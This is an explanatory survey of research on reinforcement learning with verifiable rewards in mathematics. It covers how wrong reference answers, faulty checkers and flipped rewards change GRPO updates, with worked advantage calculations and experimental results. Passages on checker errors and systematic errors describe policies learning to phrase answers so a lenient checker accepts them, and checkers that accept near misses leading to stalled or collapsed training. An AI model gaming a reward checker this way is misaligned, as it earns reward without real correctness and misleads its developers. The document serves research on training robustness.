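# How many wrong reference answers can reinforcement learning on mathematics tolerate?

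## How a reference answer becomes a reward, and how experimenters corrupt it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the model writes out a solution, and the program usually just extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer from the dataset. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checks and their errors, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

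Some of the reference answers are wrong. The reward is the only information about correctness available in training, so even a few wrong answers might do damage. To find out how many a model can tolerate, researchers deliberately corrupt a chosen fraction of the reference answers, called the noise level, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original answers. Most of these experiments use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the thresholds they find may not hold for much larger models or other families.

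### From a solution to an update

One training problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is to find how many positive divisors 9240 and 13860 have in common. The answer is 48. At each training step, the current model samples several solutions to each problem in a batch of such problems. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible solutions, and each sampled solution is called a rollout. The rollouts for one problem form a group. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used 64 problems per step with groups of 8, while Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used 256 problems with groups of 16.

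The prompt instructs the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command. Wilson and colleagues compare the contents of the last box in the rollout with the reference. A plain string comparison would reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so many groups use a library such as Math-Verify, which tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the reference answer through a mistaken argument still gets 1.

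The most common algorithm for turning these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose that of eight rollouts on the divisor problem, five end in 48, two in 64 (the number of divisors of 9240 alone) and one in 32. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Had only one rollout ended in 48, its advantage would have been about +2.65, against −0.38 for the other seven, so a rare success weighs heavily. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to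 the step.

The update then changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, more strongly the larger the advantage. Ignoring some refinements, its direction is

$$\sum_{\text{problems } x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

with $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to rollout $y_i$ on problem $x$. The refinements are mostly brakes: a clip on how far one step can move a probability and, in many set-ups, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

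RLVR uses the reference answer only in the comparison. The model is never shown that answer, so a wrong entry can affect it only by changing which rollouts receive a reward of 1. In ordinary supervised training, the model would be trained to write the stored answer, right or wrong.

### Pass@k and the usual benchmarks

After training, researchers test the model on held-out problems. The simplest measure is accuracy on a single attempt. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, always take the model's most probable next token, which gives one fixed solution per problem. Rahman and colleagues sample 16 solutions per problem and average their accuracy, which they call avg@16.

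Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. Researchers estimate it by drawing a larger number n of solutions, counting the c right ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) does with n = 32. With 4 right solutions out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. The two can move apart during training. Pass@1 rises when a model comes to give reliably an answer it used to find one time in four, and that need not add a single problem to those it could already solve with enough tries. Pass@k at larger k is closer to a count of solvable problems. It has a weakness in mathematics, where answers are often short: given enough attempts, a model can hit a small integer through bad reasoning or luck.

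Nearly every experiment uses the same few benchmarks. MATH-500 is 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. The AIME sets for 2024 and 2025 each have 30 harder competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and AMC 2023 has 40 problems. Minerva Math has 272 undergraduate science and mathematics questions from MIT's open courses, and OlympiadBench usually refers to its 675 text-only olympiad problems in English. One problem in a set of 30 is 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points on AIME alone means very little, and results on MATH-500 or averaged over several benchmarks are more reliable.

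### Wrong references, faulty checkers and flipped rewards

A reward can be wrong in two ways, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each its own rate because the two need not be equal. The false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that get a reward of 1, and the false negative rate is the share of right solutions that get a 0. Youden's J is 1 minus both rates, which equals the share of right solutions rewarded minus the share of wrong solutions rewarded. A perfect reward has J = 1, and a reward that ignores correctness has J = 0.

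These errors can come from the answer key or from the checker. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists a typical checker failure, in which a rule-based checker rejects the answer "C" when the key has "C)1000". Most errors by rule-based checkers in mathematics are rejections of correct answers like this one. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the solutions these checkers accept are correct, but that on average they accept only 86 to 93% of correct solutions. There are exceptions, such as a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Language models used as checkers tend to be more lenient. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

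A wrong reference answer can produce both errors at once. If the stored answer to the divisor problem is 64 instead of 48, every rollout ending in 48 becomes a false negative and every rollout ending in 64 becomes a false positive. A rollout ending in 32 still correctly gets 0. The error recurs each time the problem does, however the solution is phrased. A checker's errors often depend on phrasing, so a policy can learn to avoid them by writing answers in the form the checker accepts. Zhu and Kang regard checker errors as often fixable engineering faults, and wrong annotations as the lasting bottleneck.

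In a reward flip, the stored answer is right and the checker works, but the experimenter changes the finished reward from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. If the correct answer is 48, flipping the reward for every response to that problem gives 1 to any wrong answer, such as 64 or 32, and 0 only to 48. No single wrong entry in an answer key could do that, so flipping a whole problem differs from storing a wrong answer for it, even when the experiment is described as using "noisy labels".

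### How often real answer keys are wrong

Building large mathematics datasets can introduce many errors. NuminaMath, a collection of several hundred thousand competition problems with solutions, takes much of its material from web sources through text recognition and parsing. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes it as containing considerable noise from incorrect questions or answers, and filtered it by having DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and keeping only problems where the majority answer matched the reference answer. NuminaMath also has no separate answer field, so *Big-Math* (2025) had to extract the answers by searching the written solutions for boxes, which can introduce more errors. For DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 problems used in several of the noise experiments, a language model extracted the answers.

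More papers complain about wrong reference answers than measure how common they are. The highest measured rate comes from *RREDCoT* (2026), whose manual inspection of open-rs, a reinforcement learning set of 7,000 problems compiled from other collections, found "an error rate of 15", presumably per cent. Among problems marked "Hard" that looked fairly trivial and had no worked solution, almost all had a wrong answer. This matters when selecting training problems by difficulty, because a problem can look hard only because its reference answer is wrong.

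Zhu and Kang examined a subset of roughly 15,000 DeepScaleR problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers had been marked wrong. GPT-5 Pro identified 9.0% of those problems as having an insufficient reference answer, typically one valid answer where the problem admits several. That rate can't be applied to the whole dataset, because one would expect more faults among problems where a model disagrees with the reference answer. The cases found make up between 3 and 4% of the full set, but the remaining problems were not examined.

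GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has a more carefully checked answer key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports that workers solved every problem again and that problems with conflicting answers were repaired or discarded. A second check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. *KisMATH* (2025) compared answers from OpenAI's o3 model with the key on 1,000 of the test problems, followed up the disagreements, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions.

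Realistic error rates therefore run from about 2% for a checked set of easy problems to perhaps 15% for a compiled set of harder ones. Experiments at 50% or 90% are stress tests, while those at 10% are closest to training on a public dataset, provided the injected errors resemble the real ones.

### Six ways to corrupt the training signal

The experiments differ a good deal in what they put in place of the right answer, or of the right reward. With the divisor problem and its answer of 48:

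- A small arithmetic change turns 48 into 43. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* adds or subtracts numbers within 10 and randomly changes the sign, and treats the numerator and denominator of a fraction in the same way.
- A random integer turns 48 into 617. Zhu and Kang draw it from 1 to 1000, which resembles an AIME answer in form.
- A string that the model is unlikely ever to output turns 48 into something like "zq7%k". This is the recipe of Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, for a wrong answer that is unreachable, or "inactive" in their vocabulary.
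- One of the model's own mistakes turns 48 into 64. Such a wrong answer is plausible, and Yang and colleagues call it "active".
- A flip of the whole problem leaves 48 in the key, gives 0 to every rollout that ends in 48 and gives 1 to all the others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that works this way.
- A flip of single rollouts gives 0 to one of the five rollouts ending in 48 and leaves the other four their 1. Wilson and colleagues flip each reward independently with a fixed probability, and for contrast also flip the same share by a common rule that picks out the longest right and the shortest wrong rollouts.

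Some experimenters use the model's own mistakes as reference answers, and they select them in different ways. Rahman and colleagues insert the wrong answer that the model gives most often. Zhu and Kang start with wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and remove any that turn out to be right. Yang and colleagues insert wrong answers during training, taking them from the current rollouts, because a fixed list would not stay plausible. In their example, the policy gives the stored wrong answer half the time on each of 400 corrupted problems. With eight rollouts per problem, the chance that every stored answer appears at least once is only about 21%.

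Zhu and Kang also train with a format reward, which gives 1 to any boxed answer, whether or not it matches the reference answer. This serves as a baseline, because any gains from it cannot come from information about which answers are right.

### Why 40% is not always the same dose

Take a dataset with a perfect checker and corrupt 40% of the problems, chosen so that they are no easier or harder than the rest. The error rates follow from simple arithmetic, and they depend on the procedure:

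| Corruption at a noise level of 40% | Right solutions refused | Wrong solutions rewarded | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable string | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Plausible wrong answer, given by half of the wrong rollouts | 40% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Flipped rewards, by problem or by rollout | 40% | 40% | 0.2 |

Random integers and small arithmetic changes mostly belong near the first row, because a policy will seldom produce 617 or 43 for this problem, though a slightly altered answer will occasionally match a mistake the policy makes. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the policy moves towards right solutions when J is positive and towards wrong ones when it is negative. By that standard, a flipping experiment at 40% is much closer to J = 0 than an experiment with unreachable strings at the same percentage.

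J does not settle the matter either, because the two kinds of flip share a row but affect a group differently. Flipping a whole problem reverses the sign of every advantage but still separates right rollouts from wrong ones, whereas flipping single rollouts mixes them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studied flips mainly in programming tasks, recommends judging a checker by the reward contrasts it creates within a group as well as by its overall error rates. Its flips were drawn afresh during training, and it makes no claim about persistent errors, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, which recurs on every pass through the data.

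The size of the dataset also affects how many correct answers remain at a given noise level. At 50% noise, the 800 problems that Yang and colleagues use by default leave 400 correct answers, while the 2,048 that Rahman and colleagues use leave about a thousand.

The choice of problems also affects how much a corrupted answer matters. Rahman and colleagues keep only problems that the untrained model solves at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts, so nearly every problem provides a training signal, and corrupting its answer loses that signal. When Wilson and colleagues scored 256 unfiltered problems with the correct key on Qwen3-4B-Base, only 164 had both right and wrong rollouts, and the other 92 produced no update. Replacing the key for any of those 92 with a string the model would never produce would have changed nothing at that step, whereas a plausible wrong answer could have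 caused an update.

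## What a wrong reference answer does to the update on its own problem

Suppose the policy samples 16 rollouts for a problem whose right answer is 12. Six end in 12, four end in 10, and the other six end in six different wrong numbers. The effect of these rollouts on the policy depends on the stored reference answer.

If the reference answer is 12, the correct answer, the six of 16 rollouts that end in 12 get a reward of 1 and the other ten get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each of the others has −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

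If the dataset gives 10 as the answer instead, four rollouts match, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The rollouts ending in 10 have an advantage of +1.73, and the other twelve, including all six correct ones, have −0.58. GRPO makes the correct rollouts less likely along with the scattered guesses, because both got a reward of 0.

If the reference answer is 9999, no rollout matches it. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update on this problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

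| Reference answer | Advantage of the 6 ending in 12 | Advantage of the 4 ending in 10 | Advantage of the 6 scattered | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 of 16 |
| 10 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 10 of 16 |
| 9999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 16 |

If a share m of the group matches the reference answer, with 0 < m < 1, each matching rollout has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each of the others has −√(m/(1 − m)). These values don't depend on whether the reference answer is correct. Rarer matches get a larger advantage, so the wrong reference answer reinforces each rollout ending in 10 more strongly than the right one would reinforce each rollout ending in 12.

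### Unreachable and plausible wrong answers

Yang and colleagues base their two classes of wrong answer on this difference between 9999 and 10. They call a solution y to a problem x "rollout-feasible" if the current policy gives it nonzero probability, π(y | x) > 0. A wrong reference answer is plausible if it is rollout-feasible and unreachable otherwise. An unreachable answer wastes the rollouts, while a plausible one gets a positive advantage whenever the policy samples it, which makes the policy more likely to sample it again.

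Hardly any answer is strictly unreachable, because a language model gives almost every string a probability above zero. In practice, how reachable an answer is depends on the chance that at least one rollout in the group matches it, which is 1 − (1 − π)^G for an answer of probability π and a group of size G. With 16 rollouts, an answer that the policy gives a quarter of the time appears in 99% of groups, one with probability 1/16 appears in 64%, and one with probability 1/1000 appears in 1.6%. Reachability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the group size as well as on the model.

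A reference answer equal to one of the scattered numbers in the example, say 7, is an intermediate case. In a group with one 7, that rollout would have an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen would have −0.26. The update would strongly reinforce only that one rollout, and about a third of groups would contain no 7.

The definitions refer to the current policy, so an answer can move from one class to the other during training. If a model stops making a certain mistake, perhaps because of what it learned on other problems, a plausible wrong answer becomes unreachable. Yang and colleagues also assume that the policy can reach the right answer. If it can't, the correct reference answer would not produce a useful update, so a wrong one doesn't displace anything useful.

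An unreachable answer often does less harm than it does in the example, because it changes nothing for a group whose answers are all right or all wrong anyway. Such groups are common in unfiltered data. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each of 24,998 problems, and in about 65% of the groups all eight got the same reward. Xin adds that a zero advantage in such a group does not mean a zero gradient if the training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. On the problem with 9999, that penalty would still pull the policy back towards its old answers.

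### Wrong labels with mostly right rewards

A wrong reference answer doesn't always make most of the rewards wrong. With 9999 in the example, the six right rollouts wrongly get 0, but the ten wrong ones correctly get 0, so 62.5% of the rewards are correct. With 10, only the six scattered rollouts get the correct reward. In general, a wrong reference answer gives incorrect rewards only to rollouts that give the right answer or match the wrong one.

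Rewards can be much more accurate than the labels used to compute them. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key, using what they call test-time reinforcement learning. The policy samples 64 solutions to each problem, the most common final answer becomes the reference answer, and 32 of the solutions go into a GRPO update. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 37% of these majority labels were right early in training, but 92% of the rewards were. Later on, label accuracy rarely rose above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

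Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong solution gets the correct reward of 0 from a wrong label, which happens whenever the two differ. Lucky hits were common because the untrained model's errors on these problems varied widely, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. Only 8% of rewards were wrong, and since a correct label produces no wrong rewards, all of them fell on the 63% of problems with wrong labels. They made up roughly 13% of the rewards on those problems, which means that only about one solution in eight there gave either the right answer or the majority answer.

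Zuo and colleagues point out that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and scatters them more widely. They treat high reward accuracy as a reliable basis for learning, but it is a poor guide to the update on wrongly labelled problems. Suppose that of 32 rollouts, two share a wrong answer that has become the label, one is right, and the other 29 are scattered among other wrong answers. Those 29 correctly receive no reward, so 91% of the rewards are correct. Yet only the two rollouts that match the wrong label have a positive advantage, at +3.87 each.

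The policy nonetheless improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The final score is above the initial label accuracy of 37% by only about one problem out of 30, so much of the gain could come from the policy learning to give the majority answer more reliably on problems where that answer was right from the start. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model beats the original model's majority vote on other benchmarks too.

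Reward accuracy also varies more than the AIME result suggests. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it ranged from 61% to 96% in majority-vote training across seven combinations of model and benchmark. In one run, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems, reward accuracy was 94.67% in the first 15 updates and 94.21% at the end, and false positives made up 82% of the remaining errors. Majority voting makes some of this imbalance inevitable. If the label is wrong, at least as many solutions share it as give the right answer, so false positives can't be the minority. A wrong answer that the model never reaches produces only false negatives. Two sets of rewards can therefore be equally accurate even though one reinforces a mistake and the other has no effect.

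Shen and colleagues give an example with a more popular wrong answer than in the case of 12 and 10. Of 32 rollouts, 18 share a wrong answer, ten are right and four give other wrong answers. When the majority answer is used as the label, the 18 rollouts each get an advantage of +0.88 and the ten right ones each get −1.13. Each right rollout is penalised about twice as much as when the reference answer was 10. As a wrong answer becomes more popular, GRPO rewards each instance of it less and penalises every other answer more.

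The large advantages for rare matches cause a different difficulty. When the answer key is reliable, a rare match means that the model has solved a hard problem, so a large update makes sense. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with majority labels a low match rate means weak agreement, so GRPO gives the largest advantages where the label is least trustworthy. They replaced the group-relative advantages with constants in majority-vote training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH, so the effect seems real but modest. A fixed answer key has a milder version of the same ambiguity, since few rollouts may match a reference answer either because the problem is hard or because the answer is wrong.

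### Why the sign of J sets the direction

All of this concerns a single update. *Rate or Fate?* predicts where repeated updates lead. It treats one problem as a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each recurring way of solving the problem, right or wrong, is an arm, and the policy assigns a probability to each arm.

Write p for the probability of a wrong solution, TPR for the share of right solutions rewarded and FPR for the share of wrong ones rewarded, so that Youden's J is TPR − FPR. The average reward is then q(p) = TPR − Jp, with standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). On average, the advantage of a right solution exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ(p). Putting this gap into the GRPO update and taking small steps gives an equation for p:

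$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the update needs both right and wrong solutions to compare. The other comes from the way a model turns scores into probabilities: near 0 or 1, a probability hardly moves when its score changes. A fuller version of the equation has another positive factor, which depends on how concentrated the right and wrong solutions are.

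Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns the problem. If J is zero, p doesn't move systematically either way. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had to solve the problem.

In the example, the correct reference answer has J = 1. If the reference answer is 10, none of the right rollouts and four of the ten wrong ones get a reward, so J = 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. If it is 9999, no rollout gets a reward and J = 0. More generally, if the checker works, a wrong reference answer has a TPR of zero on its own problem, so J is minus the share of wrong solutions that match it and can never be positive. The positive values that come from corrupting 40% of a dataset are averages over all its problems. If half of the wrong rollouts match a plausible wrong reference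 answer, J is 1 on 60% of the problems and −0.5 on the other 40%, which averages to 0.4.

If each reward instead flips independently with probability e, then TPR = 1 − e and FPR = e on every problem, so J = 1 − 2e. J is 0.8 when 10% of the rewards flip and 0.2 when 40% flip, and it stays positive until the flip rate reaches 50%. That threshold doesn't apply to wrong reference answers, which make J zero or less on their own problems at any noise level.

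The equation describes only the average movement of the policy, so J = 0 covers two different cases. A reference answer of 9999 produces no update. When a fair coin sets the rewards, most groups contain both 0s and 1s, so the policy does move, but in no consistent direction.

*Rate or Fate?* claims that noise with J above zero changes only how fast the policy learns, not where it ends up. It estimates that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. This estimate is rough because, as Gupta and Joshi note, the signal scales exactly with J only when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. The slowdown also grows late in training. *Rate or Fate?* derives that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with perfect rewards, but only 1/t if some right solutions go unrewarded. Halving the error then requires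 doubling the total number of steps, compared with multiplying it by about 1.4 when the rewards are perfect.

### How a plausible wrong answer takes over

The bandit model also shows which answers lose probability. In the example, if the policy's probabilities equal the answers' shares in the group, the first update with the correct reference answer raises the probability of 12 by 0.138η. With 10 as the reference answer, the first update lowers the probability of 12 by 0.086η, so one visit to the corrupted problem undoes slightly over 60% of the gain from a visit to the correct version. With 7 as the reference answer, the probability of 12 falls by 0.020η, and with 9999 it does not change.

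When 10 gains probability, more than four fifths of the gain comes from the right answer, 12, although only half of the other rollouts end in 12. A common answer appears more often among the rollouts with a negative advantage, so its score falls further. The right answer loses the most probability here because the policy was already fairly good at the problem.

The equation for p correctly gives a loss here but understates it, because it assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of a reward. In this example, the answer 10 always gets a reward and the other wrong answers never do. Spreading the 40% evenly over the wrong answers gives a loss of 0.062η, while the answer-by-answer calculation gives 0.086η, about 1.4 times as large.

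J then falls from −0.4 towards −1 during training, because 10 takes a growing share of the wrong solutions and the FPR rises from 40% towards 100%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of shift to separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the solution is right, so their rates stay constant. Systematic errors depend on the problem and the output, so their rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. By this definition, a wrong reference answer is a systematic error.

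Egashira and colleagues demonstrated the shift on sums of decimal numbers, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the true value, its FPR rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, after which almost every rollout got a reward and learning stalled. Some checkers with a very low initial FPR caused a total collapse, so the initial J may be a poor predictor of the outcome. These results apply only partly to a wrong reference answer. If a checker accepts near misses, or any output containing a certain keyword, the model can exploit it on every problem with one habit, whereas learning to answer 10 earns a reward on only one problem.

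If the process runs to completion, all 16 rollouts give the answer 10 and get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the updates stop. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, any penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this by producing a stable balance at which some correct solutions survive, although very few may survive if the penalty is weak.

Majority-vote training shows this happening on real problems, because its label is often a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards a popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote then grows over the following rounds. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended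 up worse or never became right, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training.

The problems were chosen by how they ended, which guarantees some decline, so that curve alone is weak evidence. Problems rarely recovered once they had deteriorated, which matters more. By the end, 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems counted as degraded for this model, compared with only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of them reliably before training.

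Shen and colleagues show this without selecting problems. They trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 40 problems from AMC 2023. After majority-vote training, its pass@1 was 49.45% and its pass@32 was 50.00%. These are almost equal, so the model was right nearly every time on half of the problems and produced no right answer in 32 attempts on the other half. When trained with correct reference answers, the same model reached a pass@32 of 95%.

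Both experiments fit the prediction for J below zero, but under conditions that favour it, because a majority label is by definition the policy's most common answer at that moment. A wrong entry in an ordinary answer key stays fixed and may be an answer the policy seldom gives.

### The test on programming problems

The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* use programming instead of mathematics. They train Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for two epochs (1,410 steps), with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drift. Unit tests check each program. A random draw then flips the reward, with one probability for correct programs and another for incorrect ones. Each score in the table averages five runs on 594 held-out problems. The model scores 12.8% on these problems before training.

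| J | Right programs refused | Wrong programs rewarded | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of the change in accuracy in every row. Accuracy rises when J is positive and collapses when J is just below zero. It rose only 0.6 points in the run with J = 0, which also directly tests the 50% boundary for random flips.

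The equation predicts the sizes of the changes less well. At J = −0.1 it predicts a slow decline, because J is close to zero, but the model lost almost all of its ability. The runs at J = 0.3 gained only two or three points. As a partial explanation, the paper suggests that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, so more of them hit the length limit and get 0, which pushes J down further.

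The standard deviation in the equation may explain why the two runs at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. At the untrained model's accuracy, J/σ is about 1.56 when the only errors are rejections of correct programs and 0.68 when they are rewards for wrong ones, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the rejections. The late-stage rate is higher for the run with no rejections, but these runs were far from that stage, with accuracy still around 15%. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged, and the paper takes no position on this.

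*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checks the prediction with naturally occurring errors, using programs that pass weak unit tests despite being wrong. Such tests have J well above zero on average, so the equation predicts that the share of wrongly accepted programs will fall. It drifted downwards in one of the three families studied but stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long. The wrongly accepted programs that had real bugs were also concentrated in certain tasks. The average J can be well above zero even when the rewards are misleading on some problems, and this also applies to a partly corrupted answer key.

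Neither experiment uses mathematics or stores wrong reference answers. The experiments support the claim about the sign of J for random flips and, more loosely, for leaky tests. For wrong reference answers, the support for the claim comes from the advantage calculation and the results of majority-vote training.

### What the equation leaves out

The derivation makes simplifications that seem ordinary. It assumes small steps and rollouts freshly sampled from the current policy. It also describes the average update, but the update from an actual group of 8 or 16 rollouts can easily go the other way by chance.

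Describing a checker by just two error rates is harder to justify, because it ignores which wrong answer gets the reward and whether errors occur together. In Xin's groups of eight, checker errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight rollouts gave about as much information about these errors as 1.7 independent ones would. Some of this correlation may arise because the rollouts in a group share a problem of the same difficulty. A wrong reference answer always makes the errors dependent, because every right rollout in the group loses its reward for the same reason. More rollouts average out random flips, but when the reference answer is wrong they only measure the preference for 10 more precisely.

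A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so updates from other problems also change the probabilities of this problem's answers. Ignoring this is the most consequential simplification. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem at practical batch sizes. The share is presumably larger when the whole training set is 40 competition problems. But in ordinary training, whether 12 becomes less likely depends far more on the updates from other problems than on the wrong answer stored for this one.

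## When errors on many problems cancel and when they add up

Each training step sums the gradients from all the problems in a batch and uses the total to update one set of parameters. A batch of 256 problems might include one whose reference answer is 10 when the right answer is 12. The gradients from the other 255 may make careful algebra more likely, which helps with this problem too, and can then outweigh the effect of the wrong answer. When many reference answers are wrong, the outcome depends on whether their errors change the parameters in the same direction.

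Wilson and colleagues measured this for labels produced by majority vote, so their wrong labels are highly plausible answers rather than corrupted entries in an answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of DeepScaleR problems, once with the dataset's reference answers and once with majority votes. They also analysed the gradients of four other models without training them. Below, "clean update" means the update that the dataset's reference answers produce from the same rollouts.

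### How much a problem's own gradient matters

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. A large batch combines that gradient with dozens of others. With 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for 0.09 to 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it accounted for 0.83% with 64 problems. The share rose to between 3 and 30% in batches of eight, so small batches give less protection against a single wrong answer.

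These percentages make a problem's own gradient look weaker than it is, because the measure of change grows with the square of the distance moved (a step one tenth as long gave about a hundredth of the change). A share of 0.09% therefore corresponds to about 3% of the distance, and 0.83% to about 9%, which are still small parts of the total.

In the first training batch, 76 of the 164 problems with both right and wrong rollouts had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update still made right answers more probable on 82% of those 76, to a first-order approximation. Wilson and colleagues also calculated the cosine between the update and the clean gradient of each of these problems. The other problems contributed +0.075 to the cosine, almost the same as the +0.074 they contributed with reference answers. The problem's own mislabelled gradient contributed +0.007.

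It is odd that this last number is positive, because the label rewards a mistake. One possible reason is that a third of the rollouts at the first step had no readable final answer, and both kinds of label give those a 0. Even a wrong label therefore favours rollouts that finish with an answer over those that don't. If this explanation is right, some of the agreement between the two updates comes from learning to finish with an answer, which has little to do with mathematics.

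### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the noisy update into a part along the clean update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{clean}} + E_\perp$$

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the clean update that the noisy labels fail to deliver. The vector E⊥ is the misdirection, and its relative size is R⊥ = ‖E⊥‖/‖G_clean‖. The cosine between the two updates is

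$$\cos(G_{\text{noisy}}, G_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each step, so they largely compensate for shrinkage that stays constant.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. The sum of B vectors with unrelated directions grows roughly as √B, like a random walk. If the vectors share a component, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Applied to the errors and to the clean gradients, this gives

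$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

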